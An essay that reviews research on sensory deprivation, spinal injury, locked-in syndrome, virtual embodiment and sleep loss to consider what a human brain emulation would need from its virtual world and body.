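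When Doane put five students who were already hallucinating into complete darkness, the images became more vivid for a few minutes and then faded. Within two hours, the images had disappeared for three of the students and were much weaker for the other two. He also kept two students in the dark until near the end of their stay, and both saw images almost as soon as he gave them the translucent mask.

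A crude virtual world would be more like the fog. It might have smooth grey walls, a constant hum and the same pressure on every patch of skin, so the emulation's sensory neurons would receive signals that hardly changed. Switching off the virtual eyes would not necessarily produce darkness, because a living retina keeps sending irregular signals to the brain in the dark. If the builders had left out the retina and connected a camera feed directly to the optic nerve, turning off the camera would silence the nerve completely, which is closer to losing both eyes than to lying in Vernon's dark room.

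### How much was expectation?

In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe produced many of the same symptoms without sensory deprivation. They had 20 men each spend four hours alone in an ordinary, well-lit room. An experimenter in a white coat took medical histories from ten of them, asked them to sign a release form and pointed out a red "panic button". A tray of emergency drugs was in plain view. He told the other ten that they were a comparison group. The men with the panic button reported more strange perceptions, more anxiety and more trouble thinking, and they did worse on several tests.

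HumRRO got a similar result by changing the wording. It left 80 army recruits in the dark for ten minutes and then asked what they could see. Recruits who had heard that everyone has visual sensations in the dark reported more sensations, and more elaborate ones, than those who had heard that psychiatric patients report them.

The larger study by Myers and colleagues suggests that many of the images didn't require days of isolation or alarming instructions. The researchers chose 176 volunteer soldiers at random to spend four days in the dark, and more than a third left early. Those in the cubicles often saw vivid images, but soldiers from the comparison group, who had been living normally, reported equally frequent and vivid images after a short time in the dark.

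Expectation can't explain all of the hallucinations. The first McGill students described their waking dreams before the experimenters knew to ask about them. The best evidence that people can hallucinate without expecting to comes from Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost much of their sight see things that aren't there. Bonnet, an eighteenth-century Swiss naturalist, described it in his grandfather, who was nearly blind from cataracts and saw people, birds and buildings. Patients usually know that the images are unreal, and many keep quiet about them for fear that a doctor will think they have dementia.

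### Modern experiments

In 2004 Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded 13 healthy, sighted volunteers for five days. Ten of them had visual hallucinations, which generally began after the first day. Some saw only flashes or spots of light, while others saw faces, landscapes and ornate objects. They knew none of it was real. The blindfold let in no light, so darkness can produce hallucinations too, even in people who are free to move and talk. The Princeton volunteers may have come out too soon, or slept through much of their 48 hours.

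Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014) tested a much shorter period of deprivation in London, in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*. They compared 18 people prone to hallucinations with 18 who were not. Each spent 25 minutes in a dark, silent chamber and 25 minutes alone in an office. The researchers replaced the panic button used in an earlier study with a microphone. Participants rated 48 odd experiences from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 144.

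| Setting | Prone: total score | Prone: distorted perception | Not prone: total score | Not prone: distorted perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 37.0 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| Alone in an office | 36.8 | 5.8 | 19.9 | 2.1 |
| Dark, silent chamber | 49.3 | 10.8 | 27.1 | 4.9 |

The chamber raised the total score by about 12 points in one group and 13 in the other. Distorted perception rose more in the prone group, while paranoia hardly changed in either. The non-prone group scored lower in the chamber than the prone group did in ordinary life, so proneness affected scores more than the chamber did. Both groups also reported slightly more distorted perception after sitting in an office, which suggests that being alone and paying attention to one's own mind accounts for part of the effect.

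In *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, Daniel and Mason (2015) repeated the chamber test with 24 people who were prone to hallucination and 22 who were not. Proneness to hallucination best predicted how much scores rose, and anxiety at the time also helped predict it. Suggestibility and a rich fantasy life did not predict it. This makes it less likely that people were merely agreeing with odd questions, although the researchers had warned everyone that they might have "unusual sensory experiences".

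Customers in flotation tanks lie in warm salt water in the dark and quiet, and often come out calmer. In *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues (2026) review the research and conclude that short, voluntary sessions can reduce anxiety, while long or forced deprivation raises the risk of depression, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. They identify duration, choice and individual vulnerability as the main influences on these effects. But most of the evidence on long deprivation comes from prisoners, polar crews and people who have lost a sense, all of whom had other troubles. The laboratory studies better isolate the effects of missing sensory input, although the McGill students also lacked company and much of the normal feedback from their bodies. Marazziti and colleagues found no brain-imaging studies that directly measured dopamine activity during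 prolonged deprivation.

### How lost input becomes a false image

Biologists knew that muscles and nerve cells become more sensitive after losing their normal input. Doane suggested that neurons in the visual system do the same when patterned input stops, until they begin to fire without an outside cause. A modern form of this explanation is still the leading one.

Neurons tend to keep their average activity near a set level, so they strengthen their connections when they have been too quiet, just as they weaken them when they have been too active. A simple model treats a neuron's activity as

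activity = sensitivity × (input from the senses + internal signals)

Suppose a neuron receives 10 units of input from sight and 1 from internal signals, and its activity is its total input multiplied by its sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 1, its activity is 11. If the person loses their sight, activity drops to 1, and the neuron has to become 11 times as sensitive to get back to 11. Internal signals alone then drive it as strongly as sight and internal signals together did before. Real neurons have limits and may recover only part of their activity, but even a partial adjustment greatly amplifies the remaining signals.

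Amplified noise might explain flashes and dots, but noise alone doesn't explain squirrels with sacks. On a widely held view, the higher parts of the visual system constantly predict what the lower parts should be receiving, based on what the person has learned about the world. Signals from the eyes correct these predictions. When the signals stop or carry no pattern, the predictions go uncorrected, and a stray burst of activity that slightly resembles a face can make the person see one.

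This account fits only part of the timing. Neurons take hours or days to adjust their sensitivity in this way, which matches the average of about 31 hours at McGill and the onset in Merabet's volunteers but is much too slow to explain the effects in London after 25 minutes. Those effects more likely came from predictions that sensory input was no longer correcting, together with anxiety and closer attention to faint sensations that people normally ignore. An emulation could therefore have mild trouble at once and fuller hallucinations after a day or two.

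### A network that hallucinated

David Reichert, Peggy Seriès and Amos Storkey tested the explanation in software in 2013. They used a deep Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns to recognise and generate the kind of image it is trained on. Signals ran both up through its layers from the image and back down from the higher layers. They trained it on simple shapes and handwritten digits, then blanked its input.

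At first the network's activity fell and it represented nothing in particular. The researchers then let each artificial neuron adjust its excitability to bring its average activity back towards its old level. As the neurons adjusted, the network began to settle into states that represented the shapes or digits it had learned, although its input was still blank. The researchers saw this by translating the activity of the higher layers back into pictures.

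This is direct evidence that software can hallucinate in the relevant sense, without blood, hormones, fear or a panic button. It doesn't show that the network experienced anything, and a network that handles only digits is far simpler than a human visual system. The researchers also built the adjustment into the network, so their result shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to cause hallucinations, but not that it causes them in patients or that every emulation would have it.

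An early emulation might lack the adjustment, because short recordings would not reveal it. It would then not hallucinate for this reason, but its visual areas might stay abnormally quiet in monotonous surroundings, and nobody knows what that would feel like.

### What an emulation would need

Rich input to one sense doesn't seem to prevent hallucinations in another. Doane had four students wear the mask but otherwise live fairly normally, listening to the radio, talking and walking about. Two hallucinated, and one of them first did so on a walk outdoors. A virtual world with good sound and company could still cause visual hallucinations if everything in it looked blurred.

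Nobody knows how much visual detail is enough, because nobody has degraded people's sight in steps and recorded when hallucinations begin. Charles Bonnet syndrome occurs in people who can still see quite a lot, so a low-resolution picture may not be enough. But Doane cites eye surgeons who prevented delirium after cataract operations by uncovering the healthy eye early and letting patients sit up or walk. The surgeons changed several things at once, but their results suggest that people don't need perfect vision in both eyes. A sensible first target would be a scene with normal contrast, fine texture and constant small changes, at about the resolution of the person's own eyesight before the scan.

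Falling short of that target would probably not drive an emulation mad. Many people go blind in adult life and stay sane, and those who hallucinate afterwards usually understand what is happening. The problem also does not clearly get worse with time. In the study by Myers and colleagues, visual sensations did not become more frequent or intense over the four days, although restlessness did increase. The danger may be greater for an emulation of someone prone to psychosis, or for one that nobody has warned. An emulated person who hallucinated strangers in the room could reasonably conclude that the strangers were part of the virtual world.

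High speed makes technical failures more serious. At a speed factor of 1,000, the 31 hours that Doane's students took on average to start hallucinating would pass in less than two minutes of clock time. A graphics server that took ten minutes to restart could leave an emulation staring at a blank field for about a week. A simple remedy is for the software to pause the emulation whenever its input fails, so that no subjective time passes.

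If the virtual world is always crude, pausing doesn't help, and the builders might want to switch off the adjustment in sensitivity instead. Switching it off everywhere would be a mistake, because the same process keeps learning stable. Switching it off only in the visual areas would be safer, but the emulation needs to get used to virtual eyes whose signals differ from those of the old ones, and that may depend partly on neurons resetting their sensitivity. Marazziti and colleagues also cite work in which the visual areas of sighted people began to respond to touch and sound after five days in a blindfold, so the brain may put idle areas to use if it can still change.

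A limit on the adjustment looks better than a complete block. In the simple model above, neurons that could no more than double their sensitivity would raise their activity from 1 to 2 after losing sight, instead of returning to 11. They could still adapt to moderately dim or blurred input, but internal signals would never become as strong as those from normal sight. With the emulation's eyes closed, the builders could check whether the limit was low enough by translating activity in the visual areas into pictures, as Reichert's team did. This assumes that the model represents the adjustment as a separate process. If the builders had instead trained the whole emulation to match brain recordings, the adjustment might be mixed up with everything else the network had learned, leaving no single setting to change.

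## Spinal injury and locked-in syndrome: emotion without a normal body

An emulation with better virtual eyes would still lack a pounding heart, a dry mouth or a knot in its stomach, and according to one influential theory, it would therefore have few emotions. The American psychologist William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. Most people would say that fear makes us run from a bear, but James thought that the sight of the bear directly causes the running and the racing heart, and that fear is the feeling of these changes.

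The neurologist Antonio Damasio revived this theory in the 1990s and extended it to decisions. He argued that a bad option produces an unpleasant bodily feeling, which steers people away before they have reasoned about it. Other brain researchers, including Dolan in *The body in the brain* (2006), accept his general premise. Damasio also proposed that the brain can imitate the signals it expects from the body without waiting for them. A copied adult brain would presumably keep this ability.

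If James was right, an emulation without bodily signals would recognise danger without fearing it and injustice without getting angry. If Damasio was right, it would also make poor choices, unless the shortcut was enough. People tend to neglect what no longer moves them, so the emulation's values might change too.

The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in the 1920s that cats still behaved emotionally after surgeons removed the nerves that prepare the body for fight or flight. But a cat can't report whether it feels angry or only acts angry, so later researchers studied people.

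### What people with spinal injuries report

A complete spinal injury blocks signals between the brain and the parts of the body that connect to the cord below the injury. An injury in the neck therefore cuts off much more than one in the lower back. *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (Hohmann, 1966) reports interviews with 25 American veterans who had injuries at five levels of the cord. Hohmann, a psychologist and himself a paraplegic, knew all the men and asked them to compare their emotional experiences before and after the injury.

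| Feeling | Weaker since injury | Unchanged | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 |

Men with higher injuries generally reported greater losses. One man with a neck injury dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he couldn't reach it, and noticed that he wasn't afraid, although he could have burned to death. He said he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another said he still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because otherwise people would take advantage of him, but that there was no heat in it. Almost all the men, whatever the level of their injury, had become more likely to choke up at goodbyes and sad films, which James's theory doesn't explain.

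*Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings* (Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues, 1991) repeated the study with 37 patients in the Netherlands and got a different result. It separated bodily sensations, such as shaky hands, from mental responses, such as wanting comfort. Twenty-three patients could recall comparable frights from before and after the injury. Their average score for mental responses rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the score for bodily sensations stayed at 7.6. Patients injured higher on the spine reported fewer bodily sensations of fear, but their mental responses were no weaker. Most patients, including those with neck injuries, thought their emotions had stayed the same or become stronger.

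Both studies relied on memory, and their methods may have biased the results in opposite directions. Hohmann asked for a particularly notable experience from before the injury but only a comparable one from afterwards, which would make the earlier feeling seem stronger. He was also testing his own idea. Bermond's patients had to recall older events to describe life before the injury, and the memory of a fright may fade. About a fifth of them changed their minds about their own emotions after the interviewers explained the theory, so people's reports of their emotions are easy to influence.

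Later research has mostly failed to confirm a general loss of emotion. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal injuries still had intense emotions, and that many felt some of them more strongly than before their injury. In *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion* (2002), Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues avoided relying on old memories by showing pictures to 19 patients and 19 similar people without injuries. The two groups rated the pictures as equally pleasant and arousing, and the patients' emotional experience was no weaker.

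Spinal injury may still impair emotion in a smaller way. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an Italian study in which patients with complete injuries had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes, although they recognised emotions in faces normally. An emulation with a similar problem might misjudge its own emotions while still recognising other people's.

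These patients still received some signals from their bodies. They kept their hormones, the feeling in their faces, and the vagus nerve, which runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord. Bermond's patients also described emotional sensations in parts of the body where they should have felt nothing. The studies show that people can lose a large part of the body's signals and keep their emotions, but an emulation might lack even the signals these patients kept.

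### When the body stops reacting

Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease that destroys the nerves controlling automatic functions such as heart rate and sweating. Patients can move and feel touch, but their hearts don't speed up when something frightens them. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (Critchley, Mathias and Dolan, 2001) reports brain scans of such patients. They had unusual activity in regions that track the state of the body, and subtly weaker emotional responses.

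Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, tested the patients' behaviour. In one test, a gambling game, players must learn to avoid packs of cards that pay well at first but lose money overall. Damasio's colleagues had used results from the same game as evidence that bodily feelings guide decisions. The patients played as well as healthy people. They also recognised facial expressions and understood other people's thoughts normally, and scored lower only on a test of attributing emotions.

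This is good evidence against the idea that sensible behaviour requires a reacting body at every moment. But the disease begins in middle age, and Heims and colleagues suggest that decades of habit, and perhaps Damasio's shortcut, protect the patients. An emulated adult would have the same protection at first, but nobody knows whether it would last for centuries. The disease can also be an early sign of Parkinson's or a related brain disease (EANpages, *Critical review of pure autonomic failure raises awareness for early signs*), so brain damage might explain the subtle weaknesses.

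### Locked-in syndrome

A stroke in the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake and mentally intact but cannot speak or move anything except their eyes. The syndrome mainly removes control over the body, and many patients still feel a good deal. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those had not told the clinical staff.

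For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent questionnaires to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied (54%), and 65 replies were complete enough to analyse. Patients rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period they could remember, to +5, the best period before the stroke. Bruno's team classed 47 patients (72%) as happy and 18 (28%) as unhappy.

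"Happy" meant a score of zero or more. Press figures quoted in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Ethical Lessons From Locked-In Syndrome* imply that nine of the 47 happy patients scored exactly zero, so 58% of all patients scored above zero. The patients' wishes about death are also hard to reconcile with simple happiness. 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and only half of the happy patients wanted to be. But only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

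The share of the 168 patients who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 left out of the analysis were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. For most of the 168 to be happy, at least 38 of the missing patients (37%) would have to be. That is plausible but far from certain, because patients who replied but skipped the well-being questions had more pain than those in the analysis. Caregivers helped fill in the forms, which may have made the answers more cheerful. The survey also could not include anyone who had lost all means of communication.

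Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. Unhappy patients may have died sooner, but a follow-up suggests that this doesn't fully explain the pattern. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed members of the same association in 2007 and 2013 (*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, 2015). Of the 30 people who rated their lives both times, 21 gave the same score or a higher one. The team recorded only two deaths among the original 67 patients, although 28 of the 67 did not return the second questionnaire.

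*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) found across 13 studies that patients' well-being was generally reasonable and that caregivers tended to underestimate it. But between 27% and 68% of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia, depending on the study.

Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may be those who changed their needs and values, while the unhappy ones could not give up what had mattered to them before. Their survey can't confirm this. If they are right, an emulation with a poor body might have to change its values to stay sane. A mountaineer who became content without mountains would have adapted well, but their values would have changed. Improving the virtual body would reduce the need for such a change, while helping the emulation accept its body would encourage that change.

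Bruno and colleagues say that well-being may take up to a year to settle, so they recommend delaying any decision on a recently paralysed patient's request to die. At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulation would experience a year in about nine hours, so one that was desperate in the morning might have recovered by the evening. Its operators would have to take real suffering seriously without treating a temporary state as permanent.

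### Does thought fade when nothing responds?

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Some patients eventually become completely locked in, meaning that they can't move even their eyes. *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis* (Kübler and Birbaumer, 2008) pooled results from 29 patients with ALS and six with other diseases who had trained to control a computer with their brain activity. Severely paralysed patients could learn this, but none of the seven who were completely locked in could communicate.

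Kübler and Birbaumer proposed that goal-directed thinking dies out in complete paralysis. People form intentions because their actions usually have effects, and they may stop if nothing they try has any effect for long enough, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. In *Ideomotor silence* (2012), Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues developed the idea using experiments on paralysed rats, but they called their account speculation.

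Two later cases show that complete paralysis doesn't always end communication. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018) describes a 27-month study of three people with ALS, one of whom became completely locked in but could still answer yes-or-no questions by attending to flickering lights. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (2022), which Birbaumer co-wrote, describes a man with electrodes implanted in his brain. He learned to raise and lower the pitch of a tone by changing how fast his neurons fired, and used this to choose letters and write sentences at about one letter a minute.

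Neither case rules out a slower loss of thought in people who get no response at all. The first patient was already using the device when he lost his last movements, and the second got his implant soon after his eye signals became unreliable. Most completely locked-in patients still can't use such devices, for reasons that *Altered brain dynamics index levels of arousal in complete locked-in syndrome* (2023) describes as unclear. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for some of them: the disease has spread through the brain and they are no longer conscious.

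An emulation of a healthy person would not have ALS, so the only part of the patients' condition it could share is a world that doesn't respond to its actions. Its builders can easily prevent that by giving it a virtual world where it can open doors and knock over cups. The danger would come from a fault that cut the link between the emulation and its virtual muscles. At a speed factor of 1,000, the emulation would experience a six-hour fault as 250 days of complete paralysis. The software should therefore pause the emulation when its outputs fail, as well as when its senses do.

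### Living in a different body

A virtual body does not have to look like the old one, and people accept strange bodies quickly. In the rubber hand illusion, someone watches a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand in time with it. Within minutes, many people feel that the rubber hand is theirs. In 2015, Andrea Stevenson Won and colleagues gave volunteers a third arm in virtual reality, which they controlled by rotating their wrists. The volunteers soon reached targets faster than people with two arms.

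The new body can also change how people see themselves. In 2013 Domna Banakou, Raphaela Groten and Mel Slater put adults in the virtual body of a four-year-old or of an adult shrunk to the same height. Both groups overestimated the size of objects, but the group in the child's body did so by more and was also quicker to associate themselves with childlike traits. Both differences disappeared when the virtual body did not move in time with the real one.

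A virtual body can also change behaviour. Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson found in 2007 that people with taller virtual bodies bargained harder over money. A 2020 review by Rabindra Ratan and colleagues pooled 46 experiments of this kind and found a small effect, with an average correlation of about 0.24, which means that the virtual body explained roughly 6% of the variation in people's responses. Most of the experiments were short, but an emulation can't leave its virtual body by taking off a headset. A slight tendency to bargain harder might fade as the body became familiar, or might become a habit over the years. Until we know which, the safest choice is a body with the person's own height, age and face.

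An emulation that works in the physical world through a robot has another problem. Raising a human-sized arm takes about half a second, which would feel like more than eight minutes at a speed factor of 1,000. Hanson points out in *The Age of Em* that faster minds suit smaller bodies. For bodies of the same shape and material, the time a limb needs to bend back and forth is roughly proportional to its length, so

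suitable height = normal height ÷ speed factor

For someone 1.7 metres tall at a speed factor of 1,000, this gives 1.7 millimetres.

To the emulation, such a body would seem to move at a familiar pace but fall very slowly. The time to fall from a height h is √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A person falls their own height in about 0.6 seconds. The tiny robot would do it in 0.019 seconds of clock time, which the emulation would experience as 19 seconds. The emulation would have to relearn how to walk and pour a drink.

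The robot would also have to be close by. The rubber hand illusion weakens greatly when touch lags behind sight by more than about 0.3 seconds. For this emulation, that would be 0.3 milliseconds of clock time, long enough for light to travel 45 kilometres and back. Even with no other delays, a robot farther away than that would respond too late to feel like the emulation's own body. In a virtual world, the builders can avoid these problems by running the physics at the same speed as the mind.

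### What a virtual body should supply first

Builders of an emulation should give priority to hormones and blood chemistry, because people with paralysis or autonomic failure still have them and because errors in them are known to cause psychiatric breakdown. In a 1972 study of hospital patients taking prednisone, which acts like the stress hormone cortisol, 1.3% of those on low doses had psychiatric reactions, as did 18.4% of those on the highest doses. Leaving a hormone out can be just as harmful. Children who cannot make leptin, a hormone that tells the brain how much fat the body has stored, are constantly hungry until doctors give it to them. An emulation with its leptin set to zero might feel starved however much it ate in its virtual world. The builders should start with the person's own hormone levels, measured over several days before the scan, and reproduce the daily rhythm of those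 levels.

The brain monitors carbon dioxide, and a rise causes a desperate need for air. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues gave air rich in carbon dioxide to three patients who had lost both amygdalae, structures important for fear. These patients rarely felt afraid of anything, but all three panicked. If the body model set carbon dioxide too high, an emulation could feel that it was suffocating however deeply it breathed. The signals from its virtual lungs should also match its breaths.

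Hunger can be simpler once the hormones are right. An emulation doesn't need food, but it needs to feel full after a virtual meal. A steady, comfortable level would probably do at first.

Simulating a heartbeat seems less urgent, since people with autonomic failure manage without normal changes in heart rate, but a false heartbeat could still mislead. Gray, Harrison and colleagues found in *Modulation of emotional appraisal by false physiological feedback during fMRI* that people who heard a false, faster heartbeat saw more emotion in neutral faces. A steady pulse that rises with effort would therefore be better than a recording that speeds up at random. A racing heart would not be enough to restore missing fear. According to *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors*, people given drugs that arouse the body often report no emotion, or only a cold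 "as if" version of one.

People adapt best to losing movement and feeling below the neck, provided that they can still communicate. Better communication may also help, since patients in the survey by Rousseau and colleagues who relied on a yes-or-no code rated their lives lower than those who did not, although the difference was no longer clear after the team adjusted for suicidal thoughts. An early emulation could therefore probably manage with clumsy legs and numb skin if it could speak fluently. But these patients each kept some bodily signals, so their cases don't show that a person could cope with losing touch, automatic reactions and normal hormones all at once.

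## Eleven days without sleep and other sleep-loss studies

A faithful copy of a human brain might need to sleep about a third of the time, as the original person did. But anyone paying for an emulation would be tempted to keep it working without a break, because computers don't need rest.

In January 1964 Randy Gardner, a 17-year-old from San Diego, completed 264 hours awake for a school science fair (16 minutes of real time for an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000). Two friends kept watch and tested him every six hours. William Dement, a sleep researcher from Stanford, observed him for the last three days. *Neurological Findings After Prolonged Sleep Deprivation* (1965), by the Navy doctor John Ross, gives the most detailed account. Ross first examined Gardner after 252 hours, so his account of the earlier days is second-hand.

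On the second day Gardner had trouble focusing his eyes, and by the third he was moody, clumsy and nauseous. On the fourth he mistook a street sign for a person and briefly imagined he was a great football player. Later his speech slurred and he left sentences unfinished. In the last two days he suspected a radio entertainer of trying to make him look foolish. When Ross asked him to count down from 100 by sevens, he stopped at 65 because he had forgotten what he was doing.

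Gulevich, Dement and Johnson (1965) reported in *Psychiatric and EEG Observations on a Case of Prolonged (264 Hours) Wakefulness* that Gardner showed some of the usual effects of sleep loss but did not become psychotic. Near the end of the vigil, Gardner beat Dement at pinball. Dement later said that the vigil "did not cause any psychiatric problems whatsoever", according to Guinness World Records' *What’s the limit to how long a human can stay awake?*

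Dement and Ross disagreed less than an article in Psychiatric Times suggests. The article, which draws on the work of psychologist Stanley Coren, criticizes textbooks for adopting Dement's version and forgetting Ross's. But Ross also wrote that Gardner never seriously lost contact with reality, and that he was in much better psychiatric health at the end than earlier people who had stayed awake that long. Gardner himself told Michigan Public (2024) that he had no physical problems but that "the mental part is what went downhill". He slept for almost 15 hours afterwards. Ten days later he had only slight difficulty with memory, and after six weeks Ross found nothing wrong.

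### The order in which symptoms appear

*Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies in which 760 healthy people went without sleep for one to eleven nights. The symptoms appeared in much the same order in each study.

| Time awake | What typically appears |
|---|---|
| 24 to 48 hours | Distorted vision, anxiety, irritability, feeling detached from oneself, losing track of time |
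| 48 to 90 hours | Complex hallucinations and disordered thinking |
| After 72 hours | Delusions |
| About 120 hours | A sudden decline that resembles acute psychosis |

People usually doubted the first strange things they saw but came to accept them as real as the hours went on. In one study, all 12 participants hallucinated a hat.

There is little evidence for the last row. Only 24 of the 760 people were in studies that lasted 120 hours or more. In the largest study, which kept 350 soldiers awake for 112 hours, only 11% had any hallucinations or other changes in perception. In *Sleep Loss and Its Effects on Performance*, Naitoh (1969) counted seven men who had stayed awake for more than 200 hours under observation, and doubted that sleep loss alone makes healthy people psychotic. Most of the subjects who became floridly psychotic had unusual personalities or histories. Ross likewise found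 that four of five earlier subjects had a psychiatric or neurological history.

Peter Tripp, a New York disc jockey who stayed awake for 200 hours in 1959, is the usual example of the worst outcome. He saw spiders in his booth, and on the last day he fled from a doctor in a dark suit, convinced that the man was an undertaker who had come to bury him alive. But doctors had given Tripp drugs to keep him awake, which may have made his symptoms worse.

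An emulation of a mentally healthy person would probably become confused and unreliable well before it became psychotic, if it ever did. In *The Effects of Acute Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Control Mechanisms* (2025), sleep loss impaired working memory and the ability to suppress unwanted thoughts, but not the detection of faint sounds. This suggests that some hallucinations begin as intrusive memories rather than as a failure of the senses, so better virtual eyes might not prevent them.

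### Impairment that people don't notice

Gardner could win at pinball but couldn't finish a simple subtraction because sleep loss tends to cause brief failures of attention. Naitoh describes early experiments that kept people awake for 60 hours or more and found little consistent effect on their test results. The experimenters had mostly measured accuracy, and tired people can still answer correctly if they make an effort. Later researchers measured lapses, in which someone responds very late or not at all. Lapses become longer and more frequent as people stay awake, but performance between them can be normal. In one experiment, brain recordings showed that people who took five seconds or longer to respond had briefly fallen asleep.

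In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues studied how lapses in attention build up in 48 healthy adults. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, while others stayed awake for three nights in a row. Lapses kept increasing in the four-hour and six-hour groups. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, by the end the six-hour group had as many lapses as people who had missed one night of sleep, and the four-hour group had as many as people who had missed two.

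The participants hardly noticed their impairment. Their self-rated sleepiness rose in the first few days and then almost levelled off, and it did not clearly differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups. An emulation's report that it feels fine would be equally poor evidence that it is fit to work.

Van Dongen's team found that lapses increased almost in proportion to the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps four hours is awake for 20, so

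excess over two weeks = 14 × (20 − 15.84) ≈ 58 hours

For someone who sleeps six hours, the excess is about 30 hours. An emulation that never slept would add an hour of excess for every subjective hour after the first 15.84. It would reach 58 hours of excess after 74 subjective hours awake, or about four and a half minutes of clock time at a speed factor of 1,000.

Another experiment suggests that people can be slow to recover from sleep loss. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent between three and nine hours a night in bed for a week. Lapses in attention rose steadily in the three-hour group, which had not fully recovered after three nights of eight hours in bed.

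Some people cope with sleep loss much better than others, and the difference seems to be a stable trait. Van Dongen (2004) cites an experiment that kept eight people awake on two occasions. Each person's self-rated vigour fell by almost the same amount both times, with a correlation of 0.95. The sample was tiny, but an emulation project could cheaply test its own candidates this way before choosing whom to scan.

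### Moral judgement and honesty

It is harder to say whether sleep loss changes people's values. *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (William Killgore and colleagues, 2007) describes how 26 adults judged moral dilemmas when rested and again after 53 hours awake. Sleep loss slowed them only on emotionally charged dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person with their own hands to save several others. Their verdicts did not change much overall, but participants who scored low on a test of emotional intelligence were more likely to change theirs.

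The study was small, and most of the participants were men. No comparison group took the test twice while rested, which matters because people who sleep normally also change some of their answers when they face similar dilemmas a week later. The experiment was also part of a trial of caffeine gum, so some participants had probably taken a stimulant. Killgore told the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that the results don't show a decline in morality.

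Tempesta, Couyoumdjian and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of one night of sleep deprivation on moral judgments*, ran a similar test with 48 students after one night awake. The students were no more willing to accept moral violations than before, and no slower on emotional dilemmas. The study therefore did not reproduce Killgore's main result, although one night may be too short to produce it.

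How people justify their verdicts may be less stable. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* discusses an earlier study of military cadets who slept two and a half hours a night for five days. Their arguments relied less on moral principles and more on existing rules. The change was largest among cadets who reasoned most from principle when rested. Night work caused a similar but much smaller change.

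Tired people seem to cheat more when they think nobody will suffer. Dickinson and Masclet (2023), in *Unethical decision making and sleep restriction*, found more cheating in two honesty tasks after a week of short nights. In the 2021 working paper, they reported no change in how often people destroyed other participants' money out of spite.

In *Nighttime Ethics*, Dickinson (2026) had 105 people make choices for real money both in the afternoon and between three and five in the morning. At night, more of them claimed to have rolled the highest-paying number on a die. But they did not cheat more when every extra dollar came from another participant, and they were no more willing to harm others in a version of the trolley problem with real payments.

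These results suggest that a few days of sleep loss can make someone behave worse without changing most of their values. An exhausted emulation might falsify a dull log entry long before it would betray a colleague. Nobody has tested moral judgement after a week awake, and ethical rules now prevent researchers from trying.

### What sleep does

An emulation could do without sleep if tiredness is only a limitation of living tissue. Whether that is true depends on what sleep is for, and sleep probably has several functions.

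Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli of the University of Wisconsin argue that people need sleep because they learn. They think learning during the day strengthens more synapses than it weakens. If this continued, synapses would approach their maximum strength, leaving little room for new memories, so they propose that the brain weakens synapses during sleep. In 2017 they and their colleagues measured nearly 7,000 synapses in the cortex of mice and found that the area of contact between neurons was about 18% smaller after sleep than after time awake. The largest fifth of the synapses hardly changed, perhaps because they hold well-established memories. Other researchers have seen sleep create new synaptic connections after learning, so sleep probably does more than weaken synapses.

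An emulation that learns as a brain does would also have this need, whatever hardware it runs on. Suppose contact area is a good measure of strength, and each waking day adds as much strength as a night's sleep removes. After 11 days without sleep, the affected synapses would be about nine times as strong as at the start ((1 ÷ 0.82)<sup>11</sup>). If that had happened, Gardner would presumably have had seizures long before day 11, so real neurons' protection against runaway growth must work to some extent without sleep.

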